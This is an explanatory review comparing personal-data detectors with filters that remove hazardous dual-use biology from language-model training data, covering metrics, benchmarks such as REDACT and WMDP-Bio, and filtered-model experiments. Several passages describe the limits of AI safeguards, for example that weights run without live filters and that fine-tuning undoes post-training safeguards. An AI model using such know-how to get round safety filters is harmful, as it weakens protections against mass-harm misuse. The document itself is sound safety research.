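# How far results from personal-data detection carry over to filtering hazardous biology

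## The two filtering tasks and why they are compared

A content filter for a language model is software that looks for one kind of material in text and deletes, blocks or flags it. Developers run some filters on the web text used to train models and others on the messages between a trained model and its users. One common target is personal data (PII), meaning information that identifies a person or could be linked to one, such as a name, an ID number or a diagnosis. A newer target is hazardous dual-use knowledge, mainly in biology. This is scientific knowledge that has legitimate uses but could also help someone cause mass harm.

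Personal-data detection has public benchmarks and many tools. Hazardous-biology filtering has far fewer of both, and its developers can seldom show outsiders the text they are trying to filter. Results from personal-data detection would therefore be useful if they also held for hazardous biology. How far they do depends on how similar the two tasks are and on which results are in question.

### A support ticket and a virology review

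In a support ticket, a customer might tell an online shop that a parcel has not arrived and add a phone number so the courier can call before trying again. A filter for personal data should find the number and delete it or replace it with a placeholder. The ticket would still be usable, and two people asked to mark the phone number would almost certainly mark the same digits.

A review article about a family of viruses might cover years of work on how the viruses infect cells and how immune systems respond. Some of those findings might also help someone who meant harm. No string of characters identifies the sensitive passages, which share their vocabulary with the harmless ones, and specialists may disagree about whether a passage is sensitive or textbook material. Deleting the whole article would remove material that vaccine researchers rely on, but deleting only the sensitive passages requires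 someone to decide which they are. In *Enhancing Model Safety through Pretraining Data Filtering*, Chen, Tucker and colleagues (2025) describe an attempt at Anthropic to remove text about chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear (CBRN) weapons from training data. They treat it as an open question how precisely such filtering can target harmful information, since general scientific ability can serve both good and bad purposes.

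Phone numbers are an easy case for personal-data detection. Harder cases include combinations of details, such as a diagnosis, a job title and a small town, that can together identify one person without a name or number. Most biology is also far from hazardous.

### Before training or during use

A filter can be applied in one of two places. A training-data filter runs before the model is trained. The developer downloads web pages, removes menus and duplicates, runs the filter, and trains on what is left. In *Deep Ignorance*, O'Brien, Casper and colleagues (2025) removed documents about dual-use biology from a training set and then trained several models of 6.9 billion parameters from scratch. Measuring the filter's effect is the expensive part, because the developer has to train one model with the filter and another without it, as Chen and colleagues did.

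A live filter checks a user's prompt before the model answers, or the answer before the user sees it. Anthropic's *Next generation constitutional classifiers* describes filters of this type, which Anthropic trained on synthetic examples generated from a written list of what is and is not allowed. The list allows help with college chemistry homework but not with making Schedule 1 chemicals, which the Chemical Weapons Convention controls most tightly.

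Personal data and hazardous biology can each appear in training data and in live chatbot conversations. The shop's phone number might need to be removed from a training set, or masked when an employee pastes the ticket into a chatbot. A training-data filter is applied once to keep or remove the virology review as a whole, whereas a live filter checks only the particular question a user asks about it.

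Neither a training-data filter nor a live filter can replace the other. A developer who keeps the weights (the numbers that make up a trained model) on its own servers can put a live filter in front of them. Once the developer publishes the weights, anyone who downloads them can modify the model, as O'Brien and colleagues point out, and can run it without the developer's live filter. That makes training-data filtering attractive for open models. But the same team found that their filtered models could still use dangerous information supplied in the prompt, for example through a search tool. OpenAI's 2024 system card for GPT-4o gave a related reason for not relying on training-data filters alone. It said that filtering the data "cannot address nuanced and context-specific harms", so most of OpenAI's effective testing and mitigation came later.

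### Counting a filter's mistakes

Suppose the shop runs its filter over 1,000 tickets, and a careful person then reads them all. These are made-up numbers.

| | Has a phone number | Has none | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Filter flags the ticket | 90 | 30 | 120 |
| Filter lets it through | 10 | 870 | 880 |
| Total | 100 | 900 | 1,000 |

The base rate is the share of items that belong to the category, here 100 of 1,000, or 10%. Recall is the share of those items that the filter catches, here 90 of 100, or 90%. Precision is the share of flagged items that belong to the category, here 90 of 120, or 75%. The false positive rate is the share of harmless items that the filter flags, here 30 of 900, or about 3.3%. It is easy to confuse with precision because the same 30 mistakes affect both, but its denominator is the harmless items rather than the flagged ones. When the target is rare, a filter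 can have both a tiny false positive rate and poor precision.

F1 combines precision *P* and recall *R* in a single number, their harmonic mean:

$$F_1 = \frac{2PR}{P+R}$$

For the shop's filter, that comes to about 0.82. The harmonic mean stays close to the lower of precision and recall, so a filter that flags everything gets a low F1 when its target is rare.

When the target is common, accepting lower precision in exchange for higher recall can improve a classifier's F1 score. *Shieldstral* (Calvi, Sooriyarachchi and colleagues, 2026) describes a small classifier from Mistral that takes a piece of text and a yes/no question about it ("Does this content promote violence?") and returns a score. After training on public safety datasets, the classifier had a precision of 90.8% and a recall of 46.0% on a validation set, for an F1 of 61.1%. When the team added machine-written training examples,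 recall rose to 95.0% and precision fell to 75.9%, which raised F1 to 84.4%.

That looks like plain progress until one works out the base rate. Before any safety training the underlying model flagged no violations at all, and it was still right on 37.8% of the items, so roughly six in ten items in the set must have been real violations. A filter that flagged every item would have had an F1 of about 77% on that set, well above 61.1%. And if the published percentages pool all the items, the extra training examples pushed the false positive rate from around 8% to around 50%. A training-data filter with that error rate would throw away half of the harmless web. (The released classifier is better balanced. It merges several trained versions, and on the same set the merged version reached 92.0% precision with 85.7% recall.)

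A recall of 90% also means little unless the reader knows whether it counts tickets, phone numbers, whole documents or tokens (the word fragments that language models process). Rathi and Radford (2026), in *Shaping capabilities with token-level data filtering*, compared filters that delete whole documents with filters that delete tokens. They did so partly because earlier work had found unwanted passages inside otherwise harmless documents. With a document like that, such as the virology review, a document filter must either delete the harmless text too or keep the unwanted passages.

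All of these measures describe the filter. Finding out what the trained model knows or can do requires a separate capability evaluation, usually a set of exam-style questions. For biology, the usual evaluation is WMDP-Bio, a public multiple-choice test.

### Why personal data is a tempting stand-in

A stand-in domain is a safer subject that researchers study in place of a dangerous one, hoping the results carry over. Personal data has a few advantages as a stand-in for hazardous biology.

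One reason to compare the two tasks is that developers already filter personal data and harmful content in the same pipeline. OpenAI's *Privacy designed with intelligence* (2025) describes a first filtering step that excludes sites that mainly aggregate personal data, along with sites known for illegal or harmful material. OpenAI's system card for GPT-5.6 and its *Public Summary of Training Content for GPT-6 Astra* (2026) also list the reduction of personal information alongside safety filtering, which in the system card means safety classifiers for harmful content. Some developers have gone further with personal data than with specific hazards. Reflection's *Beam Model Technical Report* (2026), which covers a large open-weight model, says the company scrubbed sensitive personal data from all of its pretraining text and filtered out sexual content, but it leaves "tailored proactive detection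 for individual harms" to future training data. A developer in that position can ask what the results of its personal-data filter imply for the hazard filters it has yet to build.

Filters in the same pipeline can use different detection methods. *JoyAI-LLM Flash* (2026) describes detection logic for identity markers from around the world and a separate classifier, a small language model, for content that policy prohibits. Both run over the same web pages.

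The stronger attraction of personal data is that researchers can invent examples and publish them safely. *Forget What Comes Next* (2026), a paper about removing knowledge from models after training, uses TOFU, a public set of 4,000 questions and answers on 200 fictional authors. Their birthplaces and awards have the same form as real ones but expose nobody. Researchers can't do the same with hazardous biology, because the danger of a text comes from its accuracy.

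Biology filters are therefore hard for outsiders to check. O'Brien and colleagues built their filter using a collection of 24,453 biology documents that its owners release only to researchers who apply for access. *The Effectiveness and Durability of Pretraining Data Filtering in Protein Language Models* (2026) uses only sequences from public sources but withholds the filtered data, the model weights and the fine-tuning code. Chen and colleagues had no labelled documents to test their classifiers on, so they had a language model write both harmful and harmless ones.

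Cost is another reason to use a stand-in, and it is the one Rathi and Radford give. They could not afford to train models large enough to show measurable dangerous capabilities, so they instead tried to stop models from learning medicine while leaving their knowledge of biology intact. Their choice shows that a good stand-in probably needs to be closely related to knowledge worth keeping, as medicine is to biology, so that a filter has to separate the two despite their shared vocabulary. Removing a phone number from a ticket is different because it takes away no related knowledge that the model should keep. In this respect, medicine resembles hazardous biology much more closely than most personal data does, though it lacks the long record of public tools and benchmarks that makes personal data appealing.

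WMDP-Bio tests for dangerous knowledge indirectly. O'Brien and colleagues call its subject matter "biothreat proxy knowledge", meaning publishable biology related to biological threats, and they use it because it is harmless enough to share. An argument from personal data to dangerous biology therefore usually has two steps. The first goes from names and phone numbers to the proxy, and the second goes from the proxy to dangerous biology. Evidence about personal data is relevant only to the first step.

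### Tools, scores and habits

People who say that results "carry over" can mean quite different things, and the evidence they need differs accordingly.

A claim that results carry over may refer to the tools and the pipeline designs. This kind of transfer requires the least similarity between the two subjects, because the tool only has to do something useful on the new material, perhaps after retraining. Mistral's *Introducing Shieldstral* (2026) advertises a classifier that accepts a new policy in plain language without retraining, and Mistral's *Policy-based content moderation with Shieldstral* shows users how to apply it to financial advice or personal data by rewriting the question. Pipeline designs can also carry over. O'Brien and colleagues used a fast word lookup to pass most documents and sent the rest to a slower classifier, and they expect the method to work in other domains. It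 would probably suit any target that is rare in a very large body of text.

The claim that results carry over may also refer to scores and rankings, which makes it much bolder. In the strong version, a detector with 95% recall on personal data would have roughly 95% recall on hazardous biology. In the weaker version, only the ranking carries over, so if method A beats method B on personal data, it will also beat B on biology. Even the weaker version would be useful, because a developer could choose a method using public data and then build it in private. Checking it requires testing each of several methods on both subjects.

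Only the habits of evaluation are left, and these can carry over even if phone numbers and viruses have nothing in common. They include reporting precision alongside recall, stating the base rate, and having several people label the same text and publishing their kappa, a measure of agreement corrected for chance on which 1 is perfect and 0 is chance level. Another is attempting re-identification, which means trying to work out who a text is about after a filter has removed the identifiers. This tests whether the filter achieves its purpose, not just what it outputs.

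No published study appears to test the same filtering method on both redacting personal data and removing hazardous biology from training text. The closest comparison comes from Calvi and colleagues, whose fine-grained test gave Shieldstral an F1 of 96.9% for disclosure of personal data and 93.6% for weapons of mass destruction. These similar scores are some evidence that one tool can serve both subjects, but weak evidence that scores on one carry over to the other. Language models wrote the test items, the weapons category is wider than biology, and the negative examples, half of each test, came from a neighbouring category of harm (doxxing for personal data, conventional weapons for weapons of mass destruction). The classifier therefore had to distinguish between two kinds of harm in a short message, which is a very different task from finding the sensitive pages in a virology review. Results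 from one classifier also cannot show whether different classifiers would rank in the same order on both subjects.

Research on unlearning, which tries to remove knowledge from a model after training, comes close to comparing the two tasks. *Forget What Comes Next* tests a single method on both TOFU's fictitious authors and WMDP-Bio, and *OpenUnlearning* (2025) includes both benchmarks in one framework. But unlearning changes a model and does not detect anything in text, so it yields no precision or recall to compare. The benchmarks also differ in how the model acquires the knowledge, because researchers teach it about the fictitious authors before making it forget them, whereas it learns the biology during general training.

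Anyone comparing the two filtering tasks has to use results from separate literatures, which differ in their test sets, units of counting and labellers. When a published score for personal data is higher than one for biology, any of these differences could be the reason.

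## How personal-data detectors work and how well they score

Developers detect personal data with hand-written patterns, models that recognise names, small models trained for this task, and large language models given written instructions. Many tools combine these methods. *Mind the Gap* (Zafar and Nowaczyk, 2026) compared several tools on messy text. One line, about an invented man and town, begins "name William Stevenson address 588 Erickson Hills Suite 055 South Brandytown, PA" and continues without punctuation to give a Social Security number and a date of birth.

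### One line of text, four designs

The oldest detectors use a list of patterns called regular expressions (regexes), each describing the shape of a string. For example, a regex for three digits, a hyphen, two digits, a hyphen and four digits matches the Social Security number in the line, whatever surrounds it. Another can match a date only when "dob" comes just before it, which hides birthdays and leaves other dates alone. But no regex can describe what makes "William Stevenson" a name. A pattern for any two capitalised words would match it, but would also match most job titles and company names.

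Some numbers also contain a check digit. Card issuers choose the last digit of a card number so that the number passes the Luhn test. The test doubles every second digit counting from the right, subtracts 9 from any result above 9, adds everything up, and checks whether the total is a multiple of 10. The dummy number 4111 1111 1111 1111 gives 30 and passes. About one random number in ten also passes, so the test removes roughly 90% of chance matches. It can't be used on William Stevenson's line, because US Social Security numbers have no check digit.

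A checksum also can't show what a number is for. Hsu and Berlin (2026), in *Broad and Efficient PII Detection with Unified Labels*, describe a detector they built at Cisco. Under their written rules, 4111 1111 1111 1111 is not personal data when the text labels it an order number, but a number labeled as a credit card counts even if it fails the checksum. That seems right, since a customer who mistypes one digit has still revealed the other fifteen.

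Named-entity recognition (NER) models find names by labelling words as people, organisations or places. They train on text in which the names are already marked, and they use both the word and its neighbours to choose a label. The model that Zafar and Nowaczyk took from spaCy, an open-source library, found William Stevenson but missed South Brandytown, which a random-data generator had invented. It has no label for Social Security numbers. Without punctuation it also misjudges where names end, and in a similar line it marked "Raymond Shannon dob 09/20/1987" as one long name.

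Presidio, an open-source tool that began at Microsoft, combines the two designs. It finds numbers with patterns, checksums and nearby words, and by default it uses spaCy to find names. On the test line it found the person, the Social Security number and the birth date but, like spaCy, missed the town. Its date patterns are too broad. On messy text it caught every date of birth, but about half of the strings it flagged as birth dates were something else.

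Privacy Filter, which OpenAI (2026) released in April, is a small model trained only to detect personal data. It has 1.5 billion parameters, uses 50 million of them on any one token, and can run on a laptop. In a single pass, it scores every token against 33 labels. One label marks ordinary text. The other 32 combine eight categories, such as private person, private address and account number, with four tags that mark the beginning, inside or end of a span, or a span of one token. "William Stevenson" should get a beginning tag and then an end tag.

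If the software simply took the top label for each token, it could produce nonsense, such as an end with no beginning. It therefore picks the best sequence of labels as a whole. Leaving out the terms for the start and end of the text, it finds

$$\hat{y} = \arg\max_{y} \sum_{t} \left[ s_t(y_t) + a(y_{t-1}, y_t) \right]$$

where *s* is the model's score for a label at position *t* and *a* is a score for moving from one label to the next. Forbidden moves are ruled out. By adjusting a few of the transition scores, users can make the filter start spans more readily, which raises recall and costs precision.

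Zafar and Nowaczyk did not test Privacy Filter, but its categories cover everything in the line, including the town, which is part of the address. The filter is weak at detecting values that the text doesn't explain. In OpenAI's own tests on synthetic sentences, it found 92% of phone numbers when the explanation came before the number, 57% when it came after, and 32% when there was none.

A prompted large model needs no special training. The developer lists the categories in an instruction and asks for the matches in a structured format, and ordinary code then finds each match in the original text. Zafar and Nowaczyk used Qwen2.5-3B, a small model of this kind. It found most of the line but reported the street and town together as one address. Elsewhere it often mistook card numbers for Social Security numbers, and for 14 of the 560 messy texts its answer was too malformed for the software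 to read.

Other developers ask the model to reproduce the whole text with the personal data masked, but the model can then change other parts of the text. *PRvL* (Garza, Kotal and colleagues, 2025) gives an example in which a model added a masked name to "Thank you for your interest", though the original contained no name.

The share of items that each tool caught in the messy texts shows how unevenly the designs perform:

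| | spaCy | Presidio | Qwen2.5-3B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Person | 95% | 95% | 78% |
| Location | 46% | 46% | 47% |
| Social Security number | not scored | 100% | 92% |
| Credit card | not scored | 70% | 54% |
| Phone number | not scored | 76% | 100% |

Zafar and Nowaczyk propose running all three tools and merging the results, so that an item goes undetected only if every tool misses it. They did not test this combination, which would presumably raise recall but would also include every tool's false alarms.

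### What happens to a detected item

A detector usually outputs a list of categories with start and end positions. Separate redaction software can then delete each item, cover it with a general mask, or replace it with a label such as "private person" or a realistic fake value. *Utility-Preserving De-Identification for Math Tutoring* (2026) calls the use of fake values "hiding in plain sight", and one attraction is that any real name the detector missed is hard to tell from the fakes around it.

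In *Redacting Personal Data*, Yashwant, Sharma and colleagues (2026) replace each distinct value with its own numbered placeholder, so that a language model reading a redacted résumé can tell the applicant from a referee. However, "Andre Kowalczyk" becomes person 1 wherever it appears, while "Andre" alone becomes person 2, so a reader could conclude that the résumé describes two people.

Some mistakes that lower a detector's score don't matter for redaction. If Qwen marks a town as part of an address, or labels a card number as a Social Security number, the mask still covers it. Zafar and Nowaczyk count such cases as misses, so their warning that Qwen leaves 21% of the personal data in messy text undetected overstates how much would stay visible. But their scoring is generous in another way, because it counts any overlap as a success, even if half the address is still readable. Garza and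 colleagues scored the same outputs with and without requiring the correct label. One version of the Mixtral model masked 83% of the personal data, but only 55% with the correct label. Neither way of scoring tests whether a reader could still work out who the text is about.

Redaction can also remove too much. OpenAI's announcement of Privacy Filter shows an email about a product launch before and after masking. The filter masks the launch date along with the names, phone number and email address, although the model card defines a private date as one that identifies a private person.

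### From patient records to synthetic text

Early work was on medical records. Yashwant and colleagues recount that Latanya Sweeney's 1996 Scrub system combined templates with lists of known names, and that such tools did well on formatted identifiers but badly on names. In the 2014 i2b2/UTHealth challenge, research teams competed to remove identifiers from clinical notes, and systems that combined rules with statistical models often ranked near the top. Recurrent neural networks later reached high recall without hand-written features.

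The Text Anonymization Benchmark (TAB), which Pilán and colleagues published in 2022, did something similar for court cases. It measures both how well a system protects privacy and how much useful text survives. Both benchmarks use carefully annotated real documents, all in English. TAB is public, but researchers have to sign a data-use agreement to get the i2b2 records.

Real text with the personal data marked is awkward to publish because the markings can make it easier to identify people, so most of the newer benchmarks are synthetic. AI4Privacy's datasets fill templates with invented details, and the largest version covers 23 languages. SPY consists of invented medical consultations and legal questions. Public training data is plentiful. Hsu and Berlin trained their detector on 77 public datasets, though some of these are ordinary chatbot conversations rather than collections of personal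 data.

### REDACT

*REDACT* (Vats, Agrawal and colleagues, 2026), from the software company ServiceNow, is the most systematic of the synthetic benchmarks. It tests which kinds of text make detectors fail. Its records vary in nine features, including language, format, length, subject area and how closely the personal details cluster together. Covering every possible combination once would have taken 10,886,400 records. The researchers instead planned a set about a thousandth that size, in which every pair of values, such as Hindi with log entries or log entries with insurance, occurs at least once.

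A language model wrote the records, and software located each personal detail in the text. The filtered benchmark has 13,427 records in 25 languages, with 324,078 marked details of 51 types. Two annotators checked 510 of the details and agreed with the benchmark's type and position labels 99.1% of the time.

The team then ran five detectors on 1,000 records, 40 in each language. One of them, GLiNER, is a small model that takes as input a text and the names of the categories to find. Under the main score, a detection is correct if it has the right type and overlaps any part of the marked span.

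| Detector | F1, any overlap | F1, exact span | Recall, most sensitive tier |
|---|---|---|---|
| Presidio | 0.195 | 0.145 | 0.07 |
| GLiNER | 0.320 | 0.293 | 0.42 |
| Privacy Filter | 0.512 | 0.171 | 0.57 |
| GPT-4.1 | 0.597 | 0.558 | 0.74 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 0.636 | 0.602 | 0.77 |

The best F1, 0.636, is far below the 0.9 or more that vendors quote, though newer models than these two exist and may well do better. Privacy Filter scores well above GLiNER if any overlap counts, but well below it if the span has to match exactly.

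The most sensitive tier covers religion, ethnicity, political party, union membership, sexual orientation, criminal offences, medical details and dates of birth. Presidio's recall on this tier is 0.07, probably mainly because it doesn't cover much of this information. For example, a religion has no fixed format and is not the name of a person or place, so neither Presidio's patterns nor its NER model is designed to find one. Privacy Filter has no category for religion either. Vats and colleagues attribute much of its 0.57 recall to its broad labels for IDs and accounts.

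GPT-4.1 and Claude had higher recall on this tier than on less sensitive data. This may not hold for real documents, since Vats and colleagues warn that generated text may state a person's religion or health unusually plainly. The tiers are also uncertain, because their human annotators disagreed about them far more than about anything else.

REDACT also separates complete mentions ("John Smith") from partial ones ("J. Smith", or the last four digits of a number) and obfuscated ones. Presidio found 23% of the complete mentions, 2% of the partial ones and 7% of the obfuscated ones. GPT-4.1 found 78% of the partial mentions and Claude found 84%, but both did worse on obfuscated ones.

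The obfuscated group, though, includes both names garbled by text-scanning errors, which a filter should catch, and placeholders such as "[NAME]" from earlier redaction, which reveal nothing. OpenAI designed Privacy Filter to ignore placeholders, so some of its "misses" in this group would be correct behaviour.

The benchmark also counts the given name and family name within each full name as separate items, and all five detectors were weak on these. A tool that reports "John Smith" as one person hides the whole name but may get no credit for the given and family names.

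### A perfect score on résumés

Yashwant and colleagues, who work at the staffing company ManpowerGroup, obtained very different numbers for Presidio. They wrote a program to generate 100 short résumés, each with nine personal details to remove and six business terms to keep, such as skills and employers. Counting the surviving business terms gave them a measure of over-redaction, which REDACT's recall figures leave out. They compared four designs:

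| Design | Personal details removed | Business terms kept | Median time |
|---|---|---|---|
| Regex only | 88.9% | 100% | 0.20 ms |
| Presidio | 100% | 100% | 37.59 ms |
| Presidio for names, regex for the rest | 100% | 100% | 30.23 ms |
| spaCy's NER for names, regex for the rest | 100% | 100% | 13.48 ms |

The regex design missed only the referee's name in each of the 100 résumés. All four designs received the applicant's name in advance and searched for it, so the referee's name was the only scored item that needed named-entity recognition. The generator picked that name from a list of five. The increase from 88.9% to 100% therefore shows that spaCy can recognise five names in one fixed layout.

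The perfect score for business terms should be read with similar caution. spaCy tagged the "jack" in "pallet jack" as a person, so the team added a list of words that the software must never treat as names. Without the list, the three designs that use spaCy would have masked a warehouse skill. Yashwant and colleagues say that other kinds of text need their own word lists and tests, and that they expect some misses on real documents.

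Their timings are more informative. The fastest design with NER added 13 milliseconds to language-model calls that took a median of about nine seconds, so speed is a poor reason to rely on regex alone in front of a large model. Speed would matter more to a developer filtering billions of web pages.

### How mature is the field?

Personal-data detection is fairly mature for identifiers with a fixed format. Presidio found every Social Security number in Zafar and Nowaczyk's tests, clean or messy. Hsu and Berlin's detector found 99.9% of the email addresses in an AI4Privacy dataset, at a setting that wrongly flagged at most 0.1% of real chatbot conversations. Detectors also adapt quickly to a new subject when given labelled examples. On the SPY dataset, Privacy Filter's F1 was 0.545 as released, 0.879 after OpenAI trained it on 1% of SPY's training data, and 0.962 after 10%.

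Detectors score lower when a benchmark covers more types of personal data. Pritesh Jha's *PIIBench* (2026) merges ten existing datasets into one benchmark with 48 types. Presidio, the best of the eight detectors tested, had an F1 of 0.1385, and a model trained on AI4Privacy data had 0.0463. The scores are low partly because many of the tools don't check for many of the types. Presidio, for instance, scored zero on organisations, and it is debatable whether an organisation's name is personal data.

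A detector's score can depend as much on the labels as on the detector itself. Hsu and Berlin had a language model relabel an AI4Privacy dataset according to their written definitions. The original labels marked the code in "Don't forget to bring your YV9022888!" as a passport number, though the sentence doesn't mention a passport, and the relabelling removed many cases like it. Their detector's recall on Social Security numbers was 24% with the original labels and 92% with the new ones, for the same text and the same output. Two other language models judged a sample of the disputed items and chose the new labels about 70% of the time, so the relabelling was probably an improvement, but some labels remain in dispute.

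The ranking of detectors also changes between datasets. In *OpenAI Privacy Filter*, Uppala (2026) tested the model of that name on 32 datasets and several rival models on some of them. On AI4Privacy, Privacy Filter had an F1 score of 0.855, compared with 0.543 for GPT-4o, an older large model. On SPY's medical questions, GPT-4o scored highest at 0.702, followed by GLiNER at 0.498 and Privacy Filter at 0.464. One cause is that SPY counts only details about the person asking the question, so a filter that also masks a relative's name loses precision. Because the best method differed between these two collections of personal data, a ranking from either one is weak evidence about which method would do best on biology.

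Uppala and OpenAI also report very different scores for non-Latin alphabets. Uppala reports an F1 of 0.027 for Ukrainian and 0.038 for Persian, and suspects gaps in the training data. OpenAI reports 0.895 for Russian and 0.878 for Arabic. They tested different languages, but the larger difference is in the tests themselves. OpenAI used synthetic text full of personal details, whereas Uppala used general text and counted every person named in it, including public figures, whom Privacy Filter is supposed to ignore. That would explain why even English scored only 0.397 on Uppala's test, but not why Ukrainian scored so much lower than English. Privacy Filter is therefore probably weaker on non-Latin alphabets too, though it's uncertain by how much.

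Synthetic tests may not predict performance on real text. *Utility-Preserving De-Identification for Math Tutoring* warns that unrealistic synthetic data can make detectors look better than they are. However, Zaratiana, Lewis and Hurn-Maloney's *GLiNER2-PII* (2026) describes a detector trained entirely on synthetic text that had the highest F1 of the models compared on two sets of real legal and medical documents. This suggests that synthetic text can be good enough for training, but it doesn't show that a synthetic test would rank detectors in the same order as real documents would.

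Vats and colleagues built software to check this for REDACT but have not reported a result. Public collections of real text are much narrower than their benchmark, and a comparison with TAB would cover only English legal documents. The i2b2 records would be the natural next comparison, but getting the data-use agreement would have taken too long. For now, a hospital choosing among the five detectors would do better to test them on a few hundred of its own letters, labeled for the purpose, than to rely on the REDACT ranking.

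## How training-data filters for hazardous biology work

Developers seldom have labelled examples for comparing hazardous-biology filters, so public research relies on the WMDP-Bio test and the scientific papers behind it. A hospital comparing personal-data detectors, by contrast, can label some of its own letters.

### What WMDP-Bio tests

In *The WMDP Benchmark*, Li, Pan and colleagues (2024) set out to measure how much a language model knows about subjects close to biological, chemical and cyber weapons, without publishing anything that would help someone build one. WMDP stands for Weapons of Mass Destruction Proxy. The version in the conference proceedings has 3,668 multiple-choice questions, including 1,273 that make up WMDP-Bio.

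Biosecurity specialists first worked out how a language model might help someone misuse biology. They then wrote benchmark questions about prerequisites for the dangerous knowledge, neighbouring topics, and individual components of it. At least two experts from different organisations checked each question, and the benchmark cost more than $200,000 to make.

The team dropped any question that an expert considered sensitive. Two more specialists checked every biology and chemistry question for sensitive content, and lawyers helped check the set against US export controls. The team judged 122 biology questions too sensitive to publish and used them to test whether the public questions were a good substitute. Two language models scored about the same on the private questions as on the public ones, both before and after the team applied an unlearning method. This is decent evidence that the public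 questions can stand in for more sensitive ones. It is weaker evidence about dangerous abilities, since both sets were written through the same process and have the same format.

Low scores on WMDP-Bio are more informative than high ones. Li and colleagues argue that a model with a low score probably lacks knowledge needed for misuse, while a model with a high score may be unable to put the facts together. WMDP-Bio also leaves out practical skill, which other tests, such as the Virology Capabilities Test, try to cover. That test asks models to troubleshoot laboratory work, and its questions often depend on know-how picked up at the bench. According to the research group Epoch AI, expert virologists with internet access averaged only 22.1% on questions in their own specialties.

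Guessing can also inflate scores. Random choice among four options gives 25%, but O'Brien and colleagues found that always picking the longest answer gives 46%. Three language models scored between 50% and 55% when shown the answer options without the questions. The team therefore removed the 405 questions that all three had answered correctly this way, which left 868.

They also made a version with no options to compare, called a cloze test. The software gives the model a question, measures how probable the model finds each of the four answers, and takes the most probable as the model's choice. For an answer *a* with tokens *a*₁, *a*₂ and so on, a length *L*, and a question *q*, the score is

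$$\text{score}(a) = \frac{1}{L}\sum_{i} \log p(a_i \mid q, a_1, \dots, a_{i-1})$$

Without the division by length, short answers would tend to score higher because they have fewer tokens to predict. Some questions, such as those with "all of the above" as an option, make no sense in this format. Removing them left 1,076 questions.

### A keyword list and a small classifier

O'Brien and colleagues wanted to filter a training set of about 410 million web documents. Reading them all with a large language model would take too much compute, so the first stage is a word lookup that runs on ordinary processors. A language model extracted about 6,000 terms that rarely appear elsewhere from papers on biothreat proxy topics. Documents containing fewer than two of these terms, more than 90% of the total, go into the training set with no further check.

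Harmless biology shares much of this vocabulary, so in the second stage a small classifier, a fine-tuned ModernBERT model, reads the documents flagged by the word list. Many of these are too long for it to read at once, so the software scores each document in chunks and rejects it if any chunk scores above a set threshold. The team trained the classifier on 198,184 documents, including proxy papers, ordinary biology papers, and web pages labelled by a larger language model. Nearly all the expert-labelled examples were journal articles, so the team had a language model rewrite some of them as lectures, news-style articles and exams to make the classifier less dependent on one style of writing.

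On a test set of labelled papers and rewrites, the word list had a recall of 98% and a precision of 58%. Precision fell to 44% when the team added web pages to the test. This drop is an artefact of how the pages were selected and does not show that the list is less precise on real web text. The list had already flagged every added page, so each harmless one counted as a false alarm. The recall figure may be an overestimate, because the test papers came from the same collection as the papers that supplied the terms.

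A precision of 58% matters less in a two-stage filter than in a tool that masks names in customer emails, because a false alarm at the first stage only sends one more document to the classifier.

Running both stages over all the data added 0.83% to the computation needed to train the model. Large language models used about two thirds of that to write and label examples for the filter. Checking the documents took less than a third, so a developer who reused the same filter for a second model would need much less extra computation. The percentage would probably also be smaller for a larger model, because training on each document would take more computation while filtering it would take the same amount.

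The classifier checks only documents that the word list has flagged, so it can only reduce the number removed. The strictest version of the filter therefore omits the classifier and removes every flagged document. It removed 8.42% of the documents in the main phase of training, or about 35 million, and 9.36% in a shorter final phase, for which the team had chosen a richer mixture of scientific text and worked examples. A milder version used the word list alone in the main phase and added the classifier in the final phase, where this version removed 4.96% of the documents.

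### What the filtered models knew

O'Brien and colleagues measured the effect of filtering by comparing their filtered 6.9-billion-parameter models with an unfiltered one. All the models had the same design and settings and trained on 550 billion tokens of text, so the filtered models saw some of the remaining documents more than once. The project's computing contract was $476,000, and the team describes the models as uncompetitive with others of their size. Costs like this are one reason there are few public results.

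The table gives the accuracy of the unfiltered model and three filtered models. MMLU is a general exam covering 57 subjects, and the last column averages the MMLU score with scores on three tests of common sense and reading.

| Filter in main phase | Filter in final phase | WMDP-Bio, cloze | WMDP-Bio, multiple choice | MMLU | General average |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | None | 36.3% | 43.0% | 44.9% | 56.1% |
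| Word list | Word list | 24.4% | 35.4% | 43.2% | 55.5% |
| Word list | Word list and classifier | 26.8% | 34.0% | 44.8% | 57.9% |
| Word list and classifier | Word list and classifier | 25.7% | 35.3% | 43.9% | 57.4% |

The strict filter brought the cloze score down to chance. On the multiple-choice version, the filtered models stayed nine or ten points above chance, so the strict filter removed only about 40% of the unfiltered model's advantage over guessing. Some of the remaining advantage may come from skill at eliminating unlikely answers, even though the easiest questions were removed. Some may also come from knowledge that a model can recognise but not produce.

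A filtered model might also score badly because its training data contained fewer biology exam questions, and not because it has less knowledge of biology. The team checked this by training the unfiltered model and a filtered one on nearly 99,000 multiple-choice documents. Both gained about two points, and the gap between them stayed the same.

Another of their experiments shows how misleading this kind of test can be. To try to suppress the knowledge further, they had a language model rewrite the proxy papers with false information and trained filtered models on the result. The scores often went up instead. The models couldn't have learned correct facts from false ones, and the team suspects that the biology-themed text helped them exploit patterns in the questions.

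The main result is also somewhat circular. Li and colleagues assembled the proxy papers from those the WMDP-Bio questions were drawn from, and O'Brien and colleagues took their filter's terms and labels from the same papers, so the filter was in effect built to find the benchmark's source material. The result is a fair test of whether filtering can remove a chosen body of knowledge, but a weaker test of whether that was the right knowledge to remove. O'Brien and colleagues acknowledge that deciding what to filter would be hard in a real deployment, and they used the existing benchmark instead of drawing their own boundary.

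Filtering barely changed the general scores. MMLU fell by 1.7 points with the strict filter and by 0.1 with the milder one. These differences may be noise, because the milder filter also came with a seven-point gain at predicting the last word of a passage, which the removal of virology text is unlikely to explain. The team was surprised that removing so much harmless text didn't make the models worse, and concluded that removing too little is a more common problem than removing too much.

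That conclusion may be too optimistic for biologists. The team tracked harmless biology separately, using MMLU's high-school and college biology questions, but left out virology and medical genetics because they overlap with WMDP-Bio. A vaccine researcher would be most likely to notice a loss in those subjects. Li and colleagues had found that unlearning preserved scores on college biology but greatly reduced them on introductory virology.

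### Later training and information in the prompt

Most safeguards for open models are adjustments that developers make after the main training, and further training can undo them fairly easily. In tests by O'Brien and colleagues, filtering withstood more than ten times as much training on the proxy papers as these safeguards did. The filtered models relearned some of the material but still performed worse than the unfiltered model. Further training on unrelated text did not restore any of the knowledge.

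The team calls this resistance rather than robustness because it does not expect a filtered model to withstand unlimited good data. It hopes that such data will be hard to obtain. Assembling the proxy papers and questions took specialists and a large budget, and a truly hazardous collection might be even harder to assemble, though nobody has measured how the effort would compare with the effect.

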